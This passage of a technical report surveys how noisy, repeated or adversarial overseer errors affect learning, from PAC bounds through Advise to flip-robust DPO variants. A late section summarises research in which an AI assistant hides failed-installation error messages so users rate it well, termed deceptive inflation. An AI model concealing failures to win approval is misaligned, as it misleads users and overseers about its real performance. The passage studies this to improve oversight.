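answers. With 1,000 candidates, x = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the official needs 6,782 answers at e = 0.2 and 61,031 at e = 0.4. Doubling the number of candidates adds fewer than 400 answers at e = 0.2. Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/x instead of 1/x², but the noise factor is harder to escape. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends his result to a broad class of infinite families of rules, and the number of answers in its bound still grows with 1/(1 − 2e)².

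A door robot could use the same method by comparing a list of candidate rules, such as "the overseer approves push doors" and "the overseer approves light doors". Every answer at any door then counts for or against every rule, so the robot never has to return to a door. However, the correct rule must be on the list. If the robot's description of a door omits how it opens, every candidate rule is wrong.

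Angluin and Laird also show that the official can learn how noisy the searches are. The correct rule conflicts with the results at an expected rate of e, and no rule has a lower expected rate, so the lowest observed rate estimates e. Their procedure starts by guessing that e is below 1/4. If the lowest rate is too high for that guess, it collects more results and tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. The official only has to assume that e is less than one half.

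The factor 1 − 2e appears because random errors pull every observed rate towards one half. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, uses this to correct estimates for noise. For the door robot, we can rearrange the fourth section's approval-rate formula to find the share w of requests that are acceptable from the approval rate A:

w = (A − e) / (1 − 2e).

An approval rate of 74 per cent with e = 0.2 means that 90 per cent of the requests were acceptable. Correcting for e also magnifies sampling error. If the approval rate A is off by one percentage point, the estimated share of acceptable requests w is off by 1.7 points at e = 0.2 and by 5 points at e = 0.4.

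### Errors that the overseer repeats

Suppose the overseer has a settled false belief about 5 per cent of doors and always answers wrongly there. At the other doors, they make independent errors 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the majority answer is wrong.

| Answers per door | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majorities | 14.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

The first few repetitions remove most of the independent errors. After that, the error rate stays at 5 per cent however often the robot asks. The labels in the previous section showed signs of both kinds of error, so a real overseer's error rate probably levels off too, though at an unknown value.

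The robot can't detect this floor from its log. At a door where the overseer has a false belief, it hears the same wrong answer 15 times. If it assumes independent errors with e = 0.1, it calculates odds of 9¹⁵ to 1 in favour of that answer, or about 200 trillion to one. Its estimate of the error rate will also be too low, because the persistent errors never produce a disagreement. The average d across all doors is 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.171, from which the conversion formula gives an error rate of 9.4 per cent, although a single answer is wrong 14.5 per cent of the time.

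Answers can also be partly independent. Suppose the overseer repeats their previous answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges the door afresh. Asking repeatedly still works, but in a long series each answer counts only (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or one ninth, as much as an independent one. The robot needs about 234 answers where 26 independent ones would have been enough.

Asking other people can lower the floor. If three people each hold false beliefs about 5 per cent of doors, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong about only 0.7 per cent of doors. But if all three learned about the robot from the same faulty manual, they may share the same false beliefs, in which case the floor stays at 5 per cent.

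Learning a rule across doors can also correct persistent errors if they are scattered among unrelated doors. The overseer is still right about most doors of each type, so a rule based on how doors open will override the wrong answers. But if the overseer has a false belief about heavy push doors in general, the errors form a pattern that the robot may learn.

### Errors in the worst place

As we saw in the second section, an overseer who makes few errors overall can still mislead the robot about one kind of door. If 10 per cent of the doors are revolving doors, and the overseer is right half the time at these and always right elsewhere, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. Yet no number of answers will show the robot what to do at revolving doors. In general, if the errors can fall anywhere, an overall error rate of x/2 is enough to hide the correct answer for a share x of the queries. When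 the errors are independent and equally likely at every door, the robot can tolerate an overall rate of 40 per cent.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved a similar limit for a stronger adversary. Their learner can request examples of acceptable or unacceptable cases. With a fixed probability, the adversary, who knows the correct rule and everything about the learner, replaces the requested example with one they choose.

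We can illustrate the proof with doors. Under both candidate rules, push doors are acceptable and pull doors are not. Under rule A, red doors are also acceptable and blue doors are not, while rule B reverses the colours. Suppose rule A is correct and honest examples of acceptable doors are 90 per cent push doors and 10 per cent red doors. The adversary replaces one example in 11, always with a blue door. The learner then sees 9/11 push doors, 1/11 red doors and 1/11 blue doors.

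If rule B is correct, honest examples are 90 per cent push doors and 10 per cent blue doors, and the adversary adds red ones, so the learner sees exactly the same mixture. The adversary can do the same with the unacceptable doors, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 10 per cent of the acceptable doors.

For a learner that must be wrong about less than a share x of each kind, this argument shows that the adversary's share has to be below

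x / (1 + x).

The limit is 9.1 per cent for x = 0.1 and just under 1 per cent for x = 0.01. It applies to every algorithm, however many examples it sees. Kearns and Li also show that, for a finite set of rules, choosing the rule that conflicts with the fewest examples succeeds if the adversary's share is below x/4. The tolerable rate is therefore of the same order as the error the learner is willing to accept. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes it as well known that learners can overcome random errors at any fixed rate below one half, but that under adversarial errors the learner's own error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

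Real overseers are seldom adversaries, but someone who misunderstands one kind of door also concentrates their errors there, and this can defeat a learner just as an adversary would. The ground-truth definition of ε-consistency excludes such an overseer if ε is above one half, because the definition's minimum applies to every query.

Kearns and Li prove that a learner given only examples labelled acceptable faces the limit x/(1 + x) for most kinds of rule, even when the errors are random. A robot that kept the approvals it received and deleted the refusals could therefore lose most of its tolerance for noise.

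### Weighing answers by how reliable the trainer is

A majority vote counts each answer the same, whoever gives it, and doesn't show how sure the agent should be of the result. Advise turns the answers into a probability. As described in the first section, it assumes that a trainer is right with a fixed probability C. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced it in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for agents that learn from both a person and the environment's reward. They assume that the person knows the right answer but that noise sometimes changes what the agent hears. Under this assumption, C is the correctness rate p, and the errors are independent.

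The formula in the first section starts from even odds that an action is good and updates them with each label. If the action is good, each label is "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If the action is bad, these probabilities swap. Each "right" label therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones are as convincing as 52 "right" and 50 "wrong".

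An agent can use fewer answers on average if it stops as soon as one side has a large enough lead, instead of fixing the number in advance. With C = 0.8, a lead of four gives 99.6 per cent confidence, and the agent reaches it after an average of 6.6 answers. A fixed majority vote needs 13 to get above 99 per cent. With C = 0.6, the agent needs a lead of 12, which takes about 59 answers on average, compared with about 130 for a fixed vote.

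Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They simulated the trainer with a program so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. Advise multiplied the probabilities from the feedback by those the agent had learned from the game's own rewards. They compared Advise with reward shaping, which adds the trainer's praise and criticism to the game's score. The table shows the reward collected over 300 episodes relative to an agent that learned without a trainer, which counts as zero.

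| Trainer | Advise, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Reward shaping, Pac-Man | Reward shaping, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, comments on every action | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Right 80%, comments on half of actions | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Right 55%, comments on every action | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |

With the trainer who was right 55 per cent of the time, Advise did about as well as learning alone. Advise had the correct value of C and so gave each label little weight. Reward shaping did much worse than learning alone in Pac-Man, because the researchers had tuned its settings for perfect feedback and kept them for this trainer. They acknowledge that different settings might have done better, but someone would have to find them for each task and trainer.

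The same approach can work when an agent never meets the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to predict which actions are good from labels in similar states, and included C in the measure of error that training reduces. On a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target, they compared this with a method without C, which does not model the trainer's reliability. They tried 100 random settings of each. When 60 per cent of the labels were correct, the method without C did significantly worse on average than an agent without feedback, but their own method did not. The difference between the two methods was not significant. With the best settings from a search, the method without C did significantly better than an agent without feedback, even with 60 per cent correct labels.

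### Misjudging reliability

An agent using Advise can be badly overconfident if C is set too high. If it assumes C = 0.95 and has received two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, it calculates a probability of 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.05²), or 99.7 per cent, that the action is good. If the trainer is right only 60 per cent of the time, the correct figure is 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent. An agent that stops asking once it is 99 per cent confident would always stop at a lead of two labels. Its calculated error rate would be about 3 queries in 1,000, but its actual rate would be about 308 in 1,000.

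Underestimating the trainer's reliability wastes answers. If the agent assumes the trainer is right 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 95 per cent, it waits for a lead of 12 when two would have been enough. This takes about 13 answers per query instead of 2.2, but the agent is almost never wrong.

In Griffith and colleagues' test, overestimating the trainer's accuracy worked better than underestimating it. The trainer was right 80 per cent of the time and commented on half of the actions, and the agent assumed an accuracy of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. The agent learned about as slowly with 0.55 as it would have without feedback. In both games, it learned faster with 1.0 than with the correct value. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of the true value, though they warn that overestimating can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare.

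The paper doesn't explain the result. One possibility is that the game corrected the agent's mistakes. An agent that trusted a bad label soon lost points for it, and more feedback kept arriving, so it did better by acting on mostly good advice without waiting. An agent that relies on the overseer because its reward omits some harm gets no such correction, so a high guess of the feedback's reliability is riskier for it.

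### Estimating each trainer's reliability

With several trainers, an agent can learn who is reliable by comparing their answers, even if it never sees the truth. Suppose three people answer the same yes-or-no queries and make independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their correctness rates are p₁ and p₂ and they agree on a share a₁₂ of the queries, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

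Three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown rates. For example, if the first two agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 58 per cent, and the second and third 56 per cent, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ is 0.9. The other two rates are 0.8 and 0.6.

As with one overseer, the square root leaves a second solution, in which the three people are right with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so all of them are usually wrong. The method also requires their errors to be independent. If two people share a false belief, their agreement on it makes them look more reliable than they are.

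*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended Advise to groups of trainers. Its agent estimates the trainers' reliability and the best actions together, building on Dawid and Skene (1979). It uses its current estimates of each trainer's C to work out which actions are probably best, then updates each C according to how well that trainer's labels fit those actions. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method, variational inference, keeps a range of possible values for each C instead of one number. The agent starts from the policy it has learned from the environment's rewards. That policy gives it evidence about the best actions that doesn't come from the trainers, which can help it recognise a trainer who is usually wrong and reverse their labels.

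Erskine and colleagues first tested estimating C in a small Pac-Man game. One agent always assumed C = 0.8 and another estimated it, while the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent with the fixed assumption performed poorly when the true value was lower, while the agent that estimated C performed well at all four values. The fixed assumption gave the best result of all when it was correct, because the other agent had to use some of its feedback to learn about the trainer.

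They then simulated four trainers who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and had the agent ask only about the actions it was most uncertain about. The hardest task was controlling blood glucose in a medical simulator of type 1 diabetes. The simulated adult's glucose stayed in the target range 60.6 per cent of the time without feedback, 80.4 per cent when the agent asked about randomly chosen actions, and 88.6 per cent when it asked about the most uncertain ones. In Taxi, a simple driving game in which many routes work, choosing which actions to ask about made almost no difference. An agent that chooses its questions well, in addition to weighing the answers, can therefore sometimes manage with fewer answers.

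These trainers were programs, and in the model each one is equally reliable on every query. The model therefore doesn't fit a person who is excellent on ordinary doors but wrong about revolving ones. Erskine and colleagues list collecting feedback from people as future work.

### Following advice or filtering it

The harm from a given error rate also depends on what the learner does with each answer. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot learning to wipe a table while moving a cup out of the way. A second program, which had already learned the task, told the robot what to do in a quarter of cases. In the basic version, the robot followed all the advice, right or wrong.

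When 80 per cent of the advice was correct, the robot did about as well as one that learned alone. At 95 per cent, it did nearly as well as with perfect advice. At 75 per cent, giving advice more often slightly reduced the reward.

Much of this sensitivity comes from the task. A wrong action, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, could end the attempt with a penalty and send the robot back to the start. If an attempt includes five pieces of advice, the probability that all five are right is 33 per cent (0.8⁵) at a consistency of 0.8 and 77 per cent (0.95⁵) at 0.95. The robot also acted on each piece of advice immediately, instead of taking the majority of several answers, so a single mistake could lead it to a wrong action.

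Cruz and colleagues then let the robot ignore some of the advice at random. With poor advice, a robot that followed only a quarter of it did much better than one that followed it all. With perfect advice, following all of it worked best, although even a robot that followed a quarter of it did much better than one learning alone. Ignoring poor advice at random helped because the robot relied more on its own experience, so it didn't need to identify which advice was bad.

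A learner can also decide when to listen to advice. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, trained an agent to find an object in a maze in a copy of the video game Minecraft. The agent sought advice mainly when its predictions were poor, and one version also relied less on an adviser who kept disagreeing with it. Even when the advice was only 50 per cent accurate, the agent did as well as a version without an adviser. It isn't clear that tracking disagreement helped, because the version that did so seemed to lose the benefit of the advice as accuracy fell. The maze was more forgiving than the table, since the agent lost one point for a wrong step and could turn back.

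An adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time did not help Cruz and colleagues' obedient robot, while a trainer with the same consistency helped Griffith and colleagues' agent in both games. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to how the agents used the answers. But the tolerable error rate depends on the overseer and on whether the learner can collect several answers before it acts, how well it estimates their reliability, and what it loses by acting on a wrong one.

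## Inconsistent comparisons in training language models

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Someone who picks response A on Monday and response B on Tuesday may have made a mistake, or may find the two about equally good. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people choose less consistently when two responses are closer in quality, and uses that inconsistency to estimate how close they are. It doesn't account for mistakes separately, so researchers have had to add a way to do that.

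### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural network called the *reward model* learns the hidden scores behind people's comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the scores to the choices. If response A scores g more than response B, a person picks A with probability

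P(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

| Reward gap (g) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking A | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Chance that two answers differ (d) | 50% | 39% | 21% | 4% |

The gap can also be calculated from the choice probability, since g = ln(P/(1 − P)). If people pick A 73 times in 100, the fitted gap is about 1. If they pick A every time, the data show that A is better but not by how much, because a larger gap always fits a little better. Measuring the size of a gap therefore requires some inconsistency in people's choices.

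This fits badly with ε-consistency. If we count the higher-scoring response as correct, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses correctly only 73 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1. They satisfy the ground-truth definition with ε = 0.9 only if the scores in every pair they see differ by at least 2.2. A data set with many closely scored pairs would fail the definition even if everyone recorded the choice they intended.

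Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the language model is to produce it than the starting model was, and adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so slips distort it in the same way, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*.

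### Flips and the cap on reward gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person almost never picks the worse of two responses when the gap in quality is large. Real people sometimes do, because they misread a response or click on the wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on learning rewards from comparisons, allows for this by assuming that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however large the gap. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the error rate for large gaps is about 5 per cent.

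Suppose that each choice has a probability e of being flipped, meaning that the data set records the opposite of what the person would otherwise have chosen. If the true probability of choosing A is P, the same arithmetic as for the customs official's searches gives a recorded probability of

e + (1 − 2e)P.

With e = 0.1, a 98 per cent preference shrinks to 89 per cent, and a 50 per cent preference stays at 50. As long as e is below one half, the response that people prefer still wins more than half of its comparisons, so the order survives. (The number of comparisons needed to see the order grows with the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² from the previous section.)

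The sizes of the gaps don't survive. The recorded probability can't exceed 1 − e, so the fitted gap can't exceed

ln((1 − e)/e).

| True gap | Fitted gap, e = 10% | Fitted gap, e = 20% | Fitted gap, e = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Cap | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Small gaps between responses shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2e, and large gaps shrink much more. At e = 10 per cent, a disastrous response 8 points worse than the alternative looks barely worse than one 4 points worse.

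This can change what the language model learns even though the order is right. Suppose people compare every response with the same plain answer, which scores zero. A bolder style produces a response worth +1 four times out of five and one worth −8 otherwise. Its true average is −0.8, which is worse than the plain answer. With 10 per cent of comparisons flipped, the fitted scores are about +0.78 and −2.19, which average +0.18, so training favours the bold style. Weakening the penalty for drift would make the language model respond more strongly to the scores, but it would not correct this distortion because it would scale all the gaps alike.

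Another kind of noise puts no cap on the gaps. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) distinguish flips from *uncertainty*, under which a person behaves as if every gap were divided by a constant ω. With ω = 2, gaps of 1 and 8 become 0.5 and 4. The bold style's average becomes −0.4, so the plain answer still wins.

Easy pairs can help distinguish flips from inconsistency caused by close options, because flips occur even when the better option is obvious. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, people departed from their usual choice on easy pairs at most 1 per cent of the time. A uniform flip rate can't have been much higher than that, so most of the inconsistency on the hard pairs must have come from the closeness of the options. Treating all of it as flips would lead to a large overestimate of e.

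### Correcting for a known flip rate

Training works by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. For one comparison, let g now be the score of the response that the data set records as the winner, minus the score of the recorded loser. The ordinary loss is

loss(g) = −ln P(g).

The first variants of DPO that allowed for flips changed this loss. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes Mitchell's version from 2023, which mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

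(1 − e) loss(g) + e loss(−g).

This is a form of label smoothing, which keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one label. It doesn't remove the cap, though. When people always prefer the better response and e is 10 per cent, smoothing lowers the largest fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.5, because it acts like a second round of flips.

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, from 2024, subtracts the opposite loss instead. Its formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

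[(1 − e) loss(g) − e loss(−g)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the loss is R on the right label and W on the wrong one. The data set contains the right label with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − e)R − eW]/(1 − 2e). It contains the wrong label with probability e, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − e)W − eR]/(1 − 2e). When these are averaged using their probabilities, the W terms cancel and the R terms add up to [(1 − e)² − e²]R/(1 − 2e), which equals R. The model therefore trains, on average, as if every label were right.

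Chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect when e is high, because the weights on the two losses grow from 1.125 and −0.125 at e = 10 per cent to 3 and −2 at 40 per cent. The subtracted term also makes the loss on a single comparison fall without limit as g grows, so something else has to limit the scores.

Wang and colleagues take another route and put the flips into the prediction. Apart from a constant, their corrected loss is

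−ln(e + (1 − 2e)P(g)).

The model now predicts the recorded choices, some of which are flipped, while its scores describe the choices before flipping. The correction also weakens the effect of labels that strongly disagree with the model's scores. If the model scores the recorded winner 4 points below the loser, the ordinary loss moves the score gap towards the label with a gradient of size 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. With e set to 10 per cent, the corrected loss has a gradient of size 0.12. This helps when the label is a mistake. But if the person was right and the model has yet to learn why, the correction slows its learning, much as the door robot dismissed justified refusals at rare pull doors.

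### Guessing the rate wrongly

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real data set, so developers have to guess or tune it. The next table shows the gaps that Wang and colleagues' loss would fit, given unlimited data, when the true flip rate is 10 per cent.

| Assumed flip rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap of 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| True gap of 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | No limit | No limit |

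If the assumed flip rate is too low, the estimated gaps are still shrunk, though by less. If it is too high, the model attributes to flipped labels some disagreement that arose because the responses were close, so moderate preferences look overwhelming. At an assumed rate of 20 per cent, the estimate for every true gap above about 1.95 tends towards infinity.

Wang and colleagues prove that an overestimate is harmless, which seems to contradict the table, but they assume that the better response wins every comparison unless the label is flipped. In that case the gap between the scores should have no limit anyway. An overestimate does cause harm when the two responses are close in quality, although a real training run stops before any score becomes infinite.

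Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) show that correcting for flips can make estimates less accurate when the data contains none. The ordinary method's estimate of the true preferences had a relative error of 0.162 on such data, compared with 0.445 for robust DPO and 0.311 for an older statistical method that also assumes some flips. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (8B), which learned to write reward functions from instructions about prioritising health workers. With no added noise, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55.0 per cent, as judged by another language model, while two variants built to withstand noise had win rates of 40.0 and 35.3 per cent.

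### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers usually study flips by reversing a random share of an existing set of comparisons. Luo and colleagues did this with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public data set, and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the result. A separate reward model then judged its responses to 2,000 prompts against those of a model that was trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two models were judged equally good.

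| Win rate by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as its lower cap would suggest. Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, even though the researchers gave it the true rate.

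The last two methods assess each comparison separately instead of using a single flip rate. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust the label) through ½ (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight when the partly trained model strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO estimates whether each comparison is correct, flipped or tied. Neither method performed worse as more labels were flipped.

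The evidence that these methods work by finding the flipped labels is weak. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped comparisons, and at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped comparisons, yet had the same average win rate. Both also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. They may have corrected errors already in the data or just kept the model from fitting any label too closely.

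Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably we can tell whether a single label was flipped. If flips are as likely as not, then even if we know the true gap, g, we will be wrong with a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(g)). That is 27 per cent at a gap of 1 and 2 per cent at a gap of 4. The minimum error is higher for close calls because a flipped label then looks just like an honest choice of the slightly worse response.

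Wang and colleagues flipped 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in two sets of human comparisons, one of chatbot dialogues and one of summaries. GPT-5 judged the trained models against the ones they had started from. For Llama-3.2-3B on the dialogues, ordinary DPO's win rate was 85.4 per cent with no labels flipped, 80.4 per cent with 20 per cent flipped and 69.8 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. With Wang and colleagues' own correction, the win rates were 90.8, 90.4 and 85.6 per cent. Robust DPO did nearly as well, at 88.0, 89.3 and 84.4 per cent, and much better than in Luo and colleagues' test. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues searched for each method's best settings, while Luo and colleagues gave robust DPO the true rate of added flips.

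Another test had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the ordinary Llama reward model's picks still beat the default response 69.7 per cent of the time on the dialogues, as we would expect if the order is preserved. The picks of a smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B, beat the default only 43.9 per cent of the time, so they were worse than the default. Even though the probabilities preserve the order, a model with limited data may still fail to learn it.

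The labels in this experiment were noisier than the stated rates, because the human labels already contained errors. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25 per cent of the labels in the dialogue collection are noisy. If a quarter were already wrong, flipping 20 per cent at random would leave 35 per cent wrong, and flipping 40 per cent would leave 45 per cent wrong.

In other experiments, every method tested did worse as noise increased. In *CompassDPO* (2026), this happened on safety comparisons as random flips rose from 0 to 30 per cent, and robust DPO and label smoothing only slowed the decline. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) proposes a method that gives less weight to comparisons whose fit is fragile. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, flipping 20 per cent of labels lowered the new method's score on a test of instruction following from 35.7 to 27.8 per cent, and a standard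 method's score from 32.1 to 25.1 per cent. The new method still scored higher, but it lost 7.9 percentage points while the standard method lost 7.0.

Random labels do less damage than the same number of flipped labels, because a random label is still correct about half the time. Replacing half the labels with random ones is therefore closer to flipping 25 per cent of them than 50. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B with random labels. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were random, and to 0.532 when all of them were.

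How much noise a model tolerates also depends on the question. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements expressing a particular attitude, and flipped between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate when the model represented an attitude's positive and negative statements more differently. An instruction-tuned version, which separated the statements better, was more robust to flipped labels, and a smaller model was less robust. The same overseer could therefore be consistent enough to train one model but not another.

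These experiments all used artificial noise. Human errors are harder to study because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) fitted a reward model to all the human labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25 per cent of the dialogue labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. DPO improved the language model more with the changed labels than with the originals. This suggests that many of the reversed labels were errors, although some may have reflected a minority view or a reason that the reward model could not capture.

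### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips cancel out because they push every kind of response towards the middle, but errors that depend on some feature of the response don't cancel. People may misjudge long responses more often, for example, because long responses take more effort to read. *Learning Where It Matters* also tested labels flipped according to length, which created a bias towards shorter responses. With 20 per cent or more of the labels flipped, one noise-robust method, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO.

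Such errors were hard to undo in Luo and colleagues' simulations. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary DPO had an error of 0.591 in the direction of the preference (which features people care about, and in what proportions). RW-DPO, the best of the methods they compared, reduced the error only to 0.566. A fit to the correct labels had an error of 0.153.

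A designer who correctly guesses which feature predicts flipped labels can do better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the responses' lengths and the model's own reward gap to estimate the probability that each comparison's label was flipped. Luo and colleagues point out that such a method recovers the true preferences only if its model of the flips is correct.

### When people see only part of what the model did

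People may also make errors because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

In this example, suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −4 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair, and an untouched system is worth 0. A user who sees no error message thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is untouched and a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so the believed value of seeing no error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. When the assistant has hidden a failure, the user compares −1 with −4 and picks the hidden failure 95 per cent of the time.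 With full information, they would compare −5 with −4 and pick it 27 per cent of the time.

Two of this user's answers differ only 9 per cent of the time, so the user satisfies the pairwise definition of ε-consistency with ε = 0.1. But they choose the better outcome only 5 per cent of the time. Correcting for random flips widens the fitted gap in favour of hiding the error, from 3.0 to 3.5 if the designers assume a flip rate of 2 per cent.

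More comparisons won't help either. They bring the recorded share closer to 95 per cent, but that figure only reflects how the two logs look. Lang and colleagues prove that when each outcome always produces the same observation, standard training favours the behaviour that a person who sees only the observations would value most, even with infinitely many comparisons. Asking more people doesn't change this if they all see the same logs and interpret them the same way.

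Training can also enlarge the error, because it searches for behaviour that scores well. If the assistant tries many ways of handling a failure, the ones that look best will include those that hide the most. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the trained model makes people overestimate its performance more than they would overestimate that of the truly best behaviour. They call it *overjustification* when the model gives up some actual performance to make a good impression, such as by cluttering its output with long logs to show that everything worked. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, it involves at least one of the two.

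One exception is a user who knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about it. This user would know how often a log looks clean despite a failure, so their beliefs would be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider such a user unrealistic.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' work, the hidden context was information that people had and the reward model lacked. Here the person lacks information that the model has, so adding features to the reward model while still treating the person's choices as correct won't solve the problem.

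### Modelling what the person believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a person's feedback as a judgment of what they believed happened. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so evaluators approved. If designers know the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, the designers can treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping and reward only real grasps.

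The method assumes that people value behaviour by its features, such as "the ball was grasped". The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback follows the same sum, but uses the features they believe were present. If designers know both the real and the believed features, they can work out the weights from the feedback and apply them to the real features.

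Some values may remain unknown. Suppose the user of the installation assistant never suspects it of hiding errors. They believe that no errors are hidden in any log they see, so they give the same answers whether they would mind error-hiding slightly or a great deal, and no number of comparisons of those logs can reveal which. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, across everything they are shown, vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

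Designers could create that variety by describing a case of error-hiding and asking the user to compare it with a visible failure. Lang and Forré's framework allows for such simulated situations. The answers would show how much the user minds hidden errors, but the designers would still need their own way to detect such errors in real installations. They would also need to know what users believe. Lang and Forré suggest estimating those beliefs with large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

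## Learning which actions are permitted

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so a few wrong ones barely change its scores, but a permission may depend on one answer. If an overseer mistakenly lets the door robot open pull doors on its own, the robot can keep trying them until it breaks one. This is a *false permission*, where the agent's rules allow a forbidden action. In a *false refusal*, the rules forbid an acceptable one. A false refusal at a push door only means that a person has to open it.

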